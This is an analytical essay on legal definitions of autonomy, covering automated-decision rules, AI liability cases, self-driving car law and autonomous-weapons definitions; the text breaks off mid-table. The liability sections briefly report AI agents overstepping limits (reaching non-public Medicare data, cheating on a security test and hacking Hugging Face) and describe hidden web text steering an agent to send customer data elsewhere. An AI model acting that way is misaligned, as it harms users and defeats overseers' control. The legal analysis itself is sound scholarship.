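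The two courts disagreed about much the same review process. The District Court was satisfied that a process with human reviewers existed, but the Court of Appeal wanted Uber to prove that the reviewers could exercise judgement and had done so. The higher standard is right, because only the company has the evidence. But job titles and procedures are still indirect evidence. It would have been more informative to know how often the Kraków team cleared a driver whom the software had flagged, particularly as people often defer to software even when they can overrule it.

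The courts also disagreed about whether Uber's automatic matching of drivers to passengers affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The District Court thought that it did not, and the Court of Appeal held that it did. A single match is worth little, but a driver's income comes from hundreds of them. Anyone applying Article 22 to a system that makes many small choices has to decide whether to assess their effects one at a time or together.

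Austria had a similar dispute over software that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The data-protection authority banned the system in 2020, fearing that employment counsellors would routinely adopt its results. A federal court lifted the ban because the counsellors had the final say. After SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the software's result could itself count as a decision even if a counsellor had the final say.

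### Newer wording in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the new text, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations about this.

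The consequences have changed more than the wording. UK organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as they inform people, let them respond and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A UK lender therefore faces milder consequences than an EU lender if a court finds that its human reviewers were a formality.

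California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They cover systems that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a reviewer counts as involved only if that person:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
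- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is the most operational of the tests, since an auditor could check each condition against training records, file logs and staff permissions. It is also narrow. A 2024 draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. That came close to the SCHUFA rule, and the regulator dropped it. (New York City's law on hiring software has a similar phrase, "substantially assist or replace".)

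Colorado's new law, by contrast, can cover a system even if a competent person makes the final decision. The law, SB 26-189, is narrower than the state's 2024 AI Act, which it repealed and replaced on 14 May 2026 before that Act took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law also applies from 1 January 2027. It covers technology whose output helps to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision about a person, provided that the output materially influences that decision. Zweifel-Keegan says an output has material influence if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

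Much depends on what counts as trivial. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the Colorado attorney general's office put forward both a low and a high threshold for comment in August. The article lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can influence a decision. By late October the rules were still an interim draft. Crenshaw (2026) urged the state to narrow a presumption of material influence to match the statute, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

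In Colorado, material influence on a decision brings a technology within the law, but does not by itself determine each company's share of liability. 葉 reports that if use of the technology leads to unlawful discrimination, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended.

The EU may also reword Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. It would turn the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a statement of when organisations may make them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

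National governments have been less keen on the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop them. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents those governments, reworded the article in a later draft from May 2026 but kept it as a right. The draft's preamble still states that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take, though it should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft defines "decision" or removes "solely", so the problems in SCHUFA would remain.

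None of this is law. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not adopted one. On 19 November, campaigners were still appealing to legislators in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The original Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026.

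### One loan refusal under each wording

Suppose an agency sends a lender a low score for an applicant. The lender's software compares the score with a cut-off and marks the application "refuse". An employee who understands the score and has the authority to overrule it looks at the screen for a minute, does not open the applicant's payslips, and confirms the refusal. Employees have confirmed 97 of the last 100 such refusals.

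Now change one fact. The employee studies the payslips and bank statements, writes down reasons and then refuses the loan. The lender's employees all work this way, and they still refuse 97 of 100. Leaving aside exemptions for particular lenders, the rules would probably apply as follows:

| Rule | Employee checks only the score | Employee also studies the payslips |
|---|---|---|
| EU, the agency's score | Automated decision | Unclear |
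| EU, the lender's refusal | Probably automated | Not automated |
| UK, the lender's refusal | Probably automated | Not automated |
| California | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome |

In the original version, the employee has the knowledge and authority that California's test requires, but fails the test by ignoring other relevant information. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal would probably have called the employee's minute at the screen symbolic. The decision would probably count as automated in the UK too, because the refusal rested entirely on profiling, but the UK lender could continue the practice as long as it provided the safeguards. In the EU, both the lender and the agency would need an exception.

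In practice, California's rules might not help an applicant in either version, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial-privacy statute already covers. In Colorado, the applicant could ask for meaningful human review after the refusal, though the employee who studied the payslips may already have provided something very similar.

The agency's position in the revised version is unclear because 97 refusals out of 100 show only that the employees agreed with the score. They may have followed it, or the payslips may have led them to the same answer. The lender could find out by giving employees a sample of applications with the scores hidden, but the applicant has no way to run that test. If the employees still refused nearly everyone, the agency could argue that the lender did not draw strongly on its score, and a Colorado lender could argue that the score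 had not affected the outcome.

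## How liability law treats autonomous systems

A loan applicant can use data-protection law to get an explanation or a human review. People who have lost money or been injured usually want compensation, and a court can often award it without determining whether the software made a decision.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for incorrect advice from its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to book at full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because it accepted such claims only before the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's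 link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected these arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. None of these elements depends on whether the chatbot chose its answer. The tribunal held Air Canada liable without knowing whether the chatbot had recited an employee's script or composed its own reply, because the airline never explained how the chatbot worked.

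### California's ban on one defence

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Senate committee knew of no case won with this defence, so the law is mostly a precaution.

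AB 316 does not make anyone liable. As the committee's analysis points out, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. In an ordinary negligence case, that means showing that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss by that failure. Suppose the supplier whose account paid for the refund sues the retailer for negligence in California. The retailer can't answer that the agent did it. But the supplier still has to show that the retailer was careless, perhaps because it gave the agent access to payments without any check on the refund window. If the retailer had tested the agent thoroughly and never seen it overpay, the supplier might lose. (A claim under the supplier's contract would probably be easier.)

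The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a later analysis of the bill, records that senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence defendants could still use. The final text lets defendants present evidence on all three issues.

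Under the statute, a defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The distinction is rather thin, since an engineer might give much the same testimony in support of either argument. The permitted argument is more useful, though, because the company has to discuss what it knew and what it tested in order to make it. The retailer and the developer of the model can also still blame each other. The statute does not define "autonomously" and does not need to, since the barred defence fails whether or not the AI was autonomous.

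### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Council of the EU, 2024).

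A claimant must prove three things:

- the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires;
- the claimant suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers;
- the defect caused the damage.

According to the preamble to the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must also consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. But an unexpected accident does not by itself prove a defect. If a robot mower drives over a neighbour's foot, the neighbour can easily show that the mower was less safe than people have a right to expect. It is much harder to say how safe people have a right to expect an AI system to be when it reads X-rays and sometimes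 misses a tumour.

Finding a defect inside a neural network can also be very difficult, so the directive lightens the claimant's burden of proof. A court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the law requires a log, a missing one counts as a breach. If the technology is so complex that the case is still excessively difficult to prove after the claimant has seen the evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the damage. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this lower standard. The manufacturer can contest any of these presumptions.

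A manufacturer that argues nobody could have foreseen a defect can use the development risk defence. It must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on ignorance that results from its own inadequate testing. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. Manufacturers can also normally escape liability for defects that arose after they sold the product, but not if the cause was software that they still controlled, such as an update.

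However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover the refund taken from the supplier, and it wouldn't cover Moffatt's fare or a wrongly refused loan. The directive greatly reduces claimants' need to explain an AI system, but most of the harm AI agents cause in offices is purely financial. National rules on contract and negligence still govern those cases. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of the models.

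### When a human agent exceeds authority

Long before AI agents existed, courts dealt with people who exceeded their authority when acting for others. In agency law, a principal, such as a retailer, authorises an agent, such as a clerk, to act on its behalf. Suppose a retailer tells the clerk at its refund counter never to refund a purchase after 30 days, but she promises a customer a refund on day 45. She had no actual authority to promise it. But by putting her there, the retailer gave customers good reason to think she could approve refunds. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it binds the retailer to her promise. The retailer can then discipline her or, in principle, sue her for its loss.

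If a warehouse worker had made the same promise in the car park, the retailer would probably owe nothing unless it later approved the promise. The customer might have a claim against the worker for pretending to have authority. For injuries and other wrongs, an employer is usually liable for what employees do as part of their job, even when they disobey instructions, but not for what they do entirely for their own purposes.

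The first part of this applies quite well to software. A retailer that puts a chatbot on its customer-service page gives customers good reason to rely on the chatbot's answers, just as it does with a clerk's. Air Canada used the comparison to argue that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It did not explain why, and the argument would have been weak even for a human representative.

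A human agent who exceeds her authority can lose her job, pay damages and explain herself in court. An AI agent cannot be held to account in these ways, so the victim would bear any share of the loss that the law assigned to it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

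The scope of an AI agent's authority is also hard to determine. A human agent's actual authority covers what she reasonably believes her principal wants, given the instructions and the circumstances. For the assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, a court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood the instructions to mean, instead of what the software believed. The rule about employees who act for their own ends is harder to adapt. The OpenAI agent that accessed non-public Medicare data was apparently still working on its research task, so a human employee in its place might well have been acting in the course of the job. But if a criminal hides text on a web page that makes a company's agent send its customers' data elsewhere, a court can't easily apply the rule, because the agent has no ends of its own to separate from the company's. The court would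 do better to ask whether the company should have protected the agent against such text.

### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the misleading term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. The contract binds the people who use the programs, whether the program is an overnight reordering script or an AI agent that negotiates prices.

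Cases about mistakes are harder, because the outcome may depend on what someone was thinking. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. That would void the trades only if B2C2 had known of the mistake, and nobody at B2C2 had been watching when its program traded.

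The majority looked at what the programmer knew or had in mind when writing the program. The programmer had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer has already chosen what it will do in given conditions. For an agent built on a language model, a court would have to decide whether to consider the knowledge of the people who trained the model, the person who wrote its instructions or the manager who approved it, and possibly none of them ever thought about the price in question. The dissenting judge's approach would be easier to apply because it does not require a court to identify who made the choice.

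### A proposal based on dogs and wolves

The scheme from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that compares AI systems to animals avoids this search too. Farrar explains that it borrows from medieval English law, which treated dogs according to their danger and their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain sort AI systems in the same way:

| | Someone is accountable for it | Nobody clearly is |
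|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | "Pit bull": software that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

Autonomous systems can be compared to animals that differ in how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. Owners of low-risk systems ("Pomeranians") have to fix mistakes and compensate people. Owners of more dangerous systems ("pit bulls") have the same duties but need closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner ("foxes") are hard to control but mostly tolerable, though a creator who intentionally shared a malicious model could still be liable. Dangerous systems without an owner ("wolves") are the main concern, because regulators might find nobody to hold to account.

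A dog is in some ways a better comparison for an AI agent than a human employee is. A dog acts on its own and cannot be sued, and few people think that either fact excuses its owner. But a dog usually has one owner, whereas the refund agent has a developer, a retailer and perhaps a contractor who connected it to the payment system, and the comparison does not show how to divide liability among them. Weinstock also worries about an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, so that no person can easily reconstruct what happened. This matters much more if the subagents belong to several companies than if a single company runs them all and has to pay for whatever they do.

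The line between pit bulls and wolves is also unclear. Farrar's example of a wolf scenario is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. But OpenAI was easy to identify as the company behind the agents, so they look more like escaped pit bulls, whose owners normally have to pay for the harm they cause.

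### Automated driving

Driving has the most developed operational definition of autonomy in liability law. It started with engineers. SAE International, a standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels:

- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the car helps with steering or with speed.
- **Level 2:** the car handles both, but the driver has to keep watching the road.
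- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car drives itself in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop without help.
- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself anywhere that a person could.

The most important boundary for liability is between Level 2, where the person must watch the road, and Level 3, where they no longer have to. This boundary has little to do with the car's capability, since a Level 2 car may handle busy city streets while a Level 3 car handles only motorways.

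The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a similar distinction without using the levels. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, not a person, controls its motion, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A test driver who is ready to grab the wheel counts as monitoring, but a passenger looking out of the window does not. The definition does not depend on whether the car compares options or adapts to consequences.

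It would be hard to prove after a crash what someone had been looking at, and why. The Act mostly avoids this problem by setting requirements in advance. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular places and conditions. The authorisation also specifies how the self-driving feature switches on and off. After a crash, an investigator can start by checking whether the feature was on, which a car can record. A person who was watching the road anyway would keep the same legal protection.

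Parliament made the same change to the rules on compensation. The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) originally defined a car as "driving itself" if no individual was controlling it or needed to monitor it. The 2024 Act replaces this with a check on whether an authorised feature is engaged. The new test is much more reliable, but its validity depends on the officials who grant the authorisation. If they approve a car that needs monitoring, it will wrongly count as driving itself whenever the feature is engaged.

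The Act also assigns responsibility for the driving in advance. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes as a company or individual that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to keep the vehicle up to standard. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can fine the entity or suspend the authorisation. No equivalent requirement exists for the refund agent, so the retailer, the developer and the contractor can each blame the others.

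The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" once the self-driving feature is on. She may watch the car's built-in screen, but she must be awake, sober and able to take over. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (UK Parliament, 2024), gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. She can still commit an offence by not paying a toll or by using a car in an obviously dangerous state. A vehicle designed to travel without a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator, who detects and deals with problems during the journey.

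Nobody can rely on the immunity yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation of the Act, including authorisations. Its part on permits for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

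### A crash three seconds after a transition demand

A car that needs to hand back control issues a transition demand, a signal for the user-in-charge to take over within a set period. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period, and must cope safely if the user never responds.

The Act does not fix the length of the period, but requires it to be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The UK government notes that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, and that a draft UN regulation on automated driving would leave manufacturers to justify their own figure. In December 2025 the government asked for views on whether Britain should set a minimum.

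Suppose the period is 10 seconds. An authorised car is driving itself along a motorway while its user reads on the built-in screen. The car detects roadworks and issues a transition demand. Three seconds later, before she has touched the controls, it hits a stationary van and injures the van's driver.

1. **The user:** She has committed no driving offence. Her immunity ends only after a valid demand and the end of the transition period, and she had seven seconds left. In court she would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended, so she would need the car's log.
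2. **The insurer:** The van's driver can claim from the car's insurer, because the car caused the accident while driving itself. He has to prove his injury and that the car caused it, but he does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.
3. **The authorised self-driving entity:** It has to deal with the regulator, which will want to know why the car did not drive safely during the transition period.

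Small changes to the facts affect whether prosecutors could charge the user with a driving offence:

| What happened | Could she face a charge? |
|---|---|
| She did not respond, and the car crashed after 3 seconds | No |
| She took the wheel after 2 seconds, when even a careful driver could not have avoided the crash | No |
| She took the wheel after 2 seconds and caused the crash by swerving carelessly | Yes |
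| She did not respond, and the crash came after 13 seconds | Yes |
| The same, but the car caused the crash by failing to deal safely with her lack of response | No |

In the last case, she would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The car is selecting its speed and lane at both the third second and the thirteenth, but who answers for it in criminal law changes in between. The Act allows for this. It treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of other laws, but adds that this does not mean she brought about behaviour that was in fact the car's.

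The result also depends heavily on the length of the transition period, which the government has yet to set. If it were two seconds, the user could face a charge for the original crash at three seconds, even though she had done nothing differently. Ten seconds seems a more reasonable time to look up from a screen and understand what is happening on a motorway, but any fixed period will be too short for some people and situations.

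### Shared fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the fault for a crash on 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

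Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that blaming the driver had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In McGee's case, the victims were bystanders, and the judge let a jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

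According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo for their losses. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owes about $243 million.

The judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of those damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page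 from a business lobby that supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

McGee's crash also shows why the British definition needs its authorisation step. While he was looking for his phone, nobody was monitoring the car. If the definition depended only on whether someone was actually monitoring the car, a driver could make it count as autonomous by looking away. Under the British Act, McGee could have claimed immunity only if the government had authorised Autopilot as a self-driving feature, and a system that needs constant supervision would not qualify.

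Drivers may misunderstand which kind of system they have, particularly if the advertising is vague. Tesla argued at trial that Autopilot was never a substitute for an attentive driver, but Hanson Bridgett notes that the company made bold claims when describing its features. New British rules will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

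Unlike an all-or-nothing rule, the jury's percentages can reflect both that McGee stopped looking and that Tesla may have made it too easy for him to do so. But the jury didn't derive the 67% and 33% from any measurement. Another jury could have split the fault equally on the same evidence, which would have cost Tesla about $22 million more in compensation. Jurors may also put too much blame on the person closest to the accident, as employers sometimes do with workers who supervise machines.

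The effect of dividing fault between driver and manufacturer depends on the legal system. In California, AB 316 would still let Tesla present evidence of McGee's fault. Under the EU directive, the driver's fault would not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owed bystanders. According to its preamble, manufacturers of machinery should also anticipate a user's foreseeable lack of concentration. If a European court had found a defect and valued the losses as the Florida jury did, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation. Any dispute over McGee's share would have been between Tesla and McGee.

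## How weapons policy defines an autonomous decision

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. While courts usually look at a car or a chatbot after someone has lost money or been hurt, armed forces have to classify a weapon before they use it, because an autonomous weapon may need extra approval and some governments want to ban certain types.

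The best-known definition comes from US policy, adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, to engage.

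This is a functional test, so it does not matter whether the weapon learns, plans or behaves unexpectedly. A crude missile that finds its own target is autonomous in this sense, while a drone that flies itself for hours is not if a person picks what it hits.

The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human". The change probably makes no difference because, as Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

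The directive has two other classes:

- An **operator-supervised** weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This is roughly a human on the loop.
- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A homing missile fired at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

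The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, can move between classes. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode, in which it selects and shoots at them faster than any human could.

The classification determines how much review a weapon needs. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised defences like the Phalanx when they fire only at objects, not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, stresses that it bans no type of autonomous weapon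 and does not require a human in the loop.

### What a weapon can do and how people use it

A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if people intend to use it only on targets they have selected, so the same drone can meet both definitions.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, the Altius counts as semi-autonomous because of how it is operated. The directive partly addresses such cases by requiring the senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and by barring commanders from using a weapon outside its approved class without permission.

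After a strike, people outside the military may struggle to tell which mode the weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Examining the wreckage could not settle the disagreement, because the same drone can operate in either mode. An investigator would need the drone's logs, which its owner has little reason to share.

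### A tank formation that scatters

Under the directive, a specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as all tanks of one model, does not count.

The directive is stricter than the reasoning that attributes a cash machine's refusals to the bank because the bank set the rule. A commander who tells a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model has also set a rule, but the directive treats the drone as selecting the target. The difference is justified because the law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each attack, and a rule about tank models does not account for a tank parked beside a clinic.

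Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify under the definition. A brigade launches a drone swarm to destroy a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover.

The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because the commander chose a particular formation. Once that formation breaks up, the commander's choice may no longer apply, depending on whether "group" means the formation or the vehicles in it. If it means the formation, the group no longer exists. If it means the vehicles, the choice still covers them, but only if the drones can tell them apart from other tanks nearby.

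The second reading seems more sensible, since a tank does not become a different target by driving into a wood. It gives different answers for different drones in the same swarm:

| What the drone does | Who selected the tank? |
|---|---|
| Follows one tank from the original formation without losing sight of it, then hits it | The commander |
| Loses the tank, then recognises it by distinctive damage | The commander, if the recognition is reliable |
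| Searches the area and hits a tank of the same model | The drone |
| Sends a picture to an operator, who approves the strike | The operator |

An investigator could check this from tracking logs. Even if the drone in the third row hit a tank from the original formation, it would still have selected the target itself, because it would have hit any other tank of that model too.

Under the directive, a weapon must stop or get new input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement in line with its commander's and operator's intentions. This rule is hard to apply because the commander may have intended only to destroy "those tanks", without considering what should happen if they moved.

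Jamming makes this worse, since the drones may be unable to contact an operator. The Department of Defense's 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were lost, they would not select any targets beyond those an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 revision dropped this explicit rule. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies something similar, but the older rule was clearer and easier to test.

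The Pentagon also classifies weapons, not individual strikes. It could have correctly approved this swarm as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended it to hunt for tanks, even if the swarm then chose its own targets that afternoon. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law of war. At the very least, the commander should have expected the tanks to scatter, and someone should have decided beforehand what the swarm would do if they did.

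### The UN draft

Since 2016, a UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

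The draft adds that a system is not excluded merely because a person set the parameters of its targets. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair's team had added this clause and put the word "identify" back.

These changes pull in opposite directions. Requiring a system to identify, select *and* engage makes the definition narrower. Suppose an operator marks 20 vehicles on a screen as hostile and lets a swarm choose which five to destroy. The swarm selects and engages, but a government could argue that the operator did the identifying and that the system therefore falls outside the definition. (Under the US directive, the swarm would probably be semi-autonomous if the 20 vehicles formed a discrete group.)

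The clause on parameters makes the definition harder to evade. Without it, a government could claim that a person had already selected the targets by typing in "tanks of this model, in this valley, before noon". The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the final version of the clause at the closing session in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition still covers a system that chooses targets within a class set by a person. The UN and US definitions agree on this point.

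States also argued over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The December draft made the word less important by including systems that people can use without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

### The Red Cross, China and the Harpy

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out a broader definition, which covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a tank. The person does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may never know them.

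The ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, banning those that target human beings, and restricting the rest. In August 2026, the ICRC and the UN renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions short of a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

China's 2018 position paper for the UN group was far narrower. It listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

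- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon like this, so a government could support banning it without giving up anything it was likely to buy. In 2022 China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have features of this kind, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. In 2026 it also joined the consensus on the UN group's final report, accepting a much wider description as a basis for discussion.

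The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, shows how much these differences matter. Its operator launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The operator has chosen a type of target and a place, but not a particular radar. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Taken at face value, the four definitions cover the following weapons:

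| Weapon | US directive | UN draft | ICRC | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
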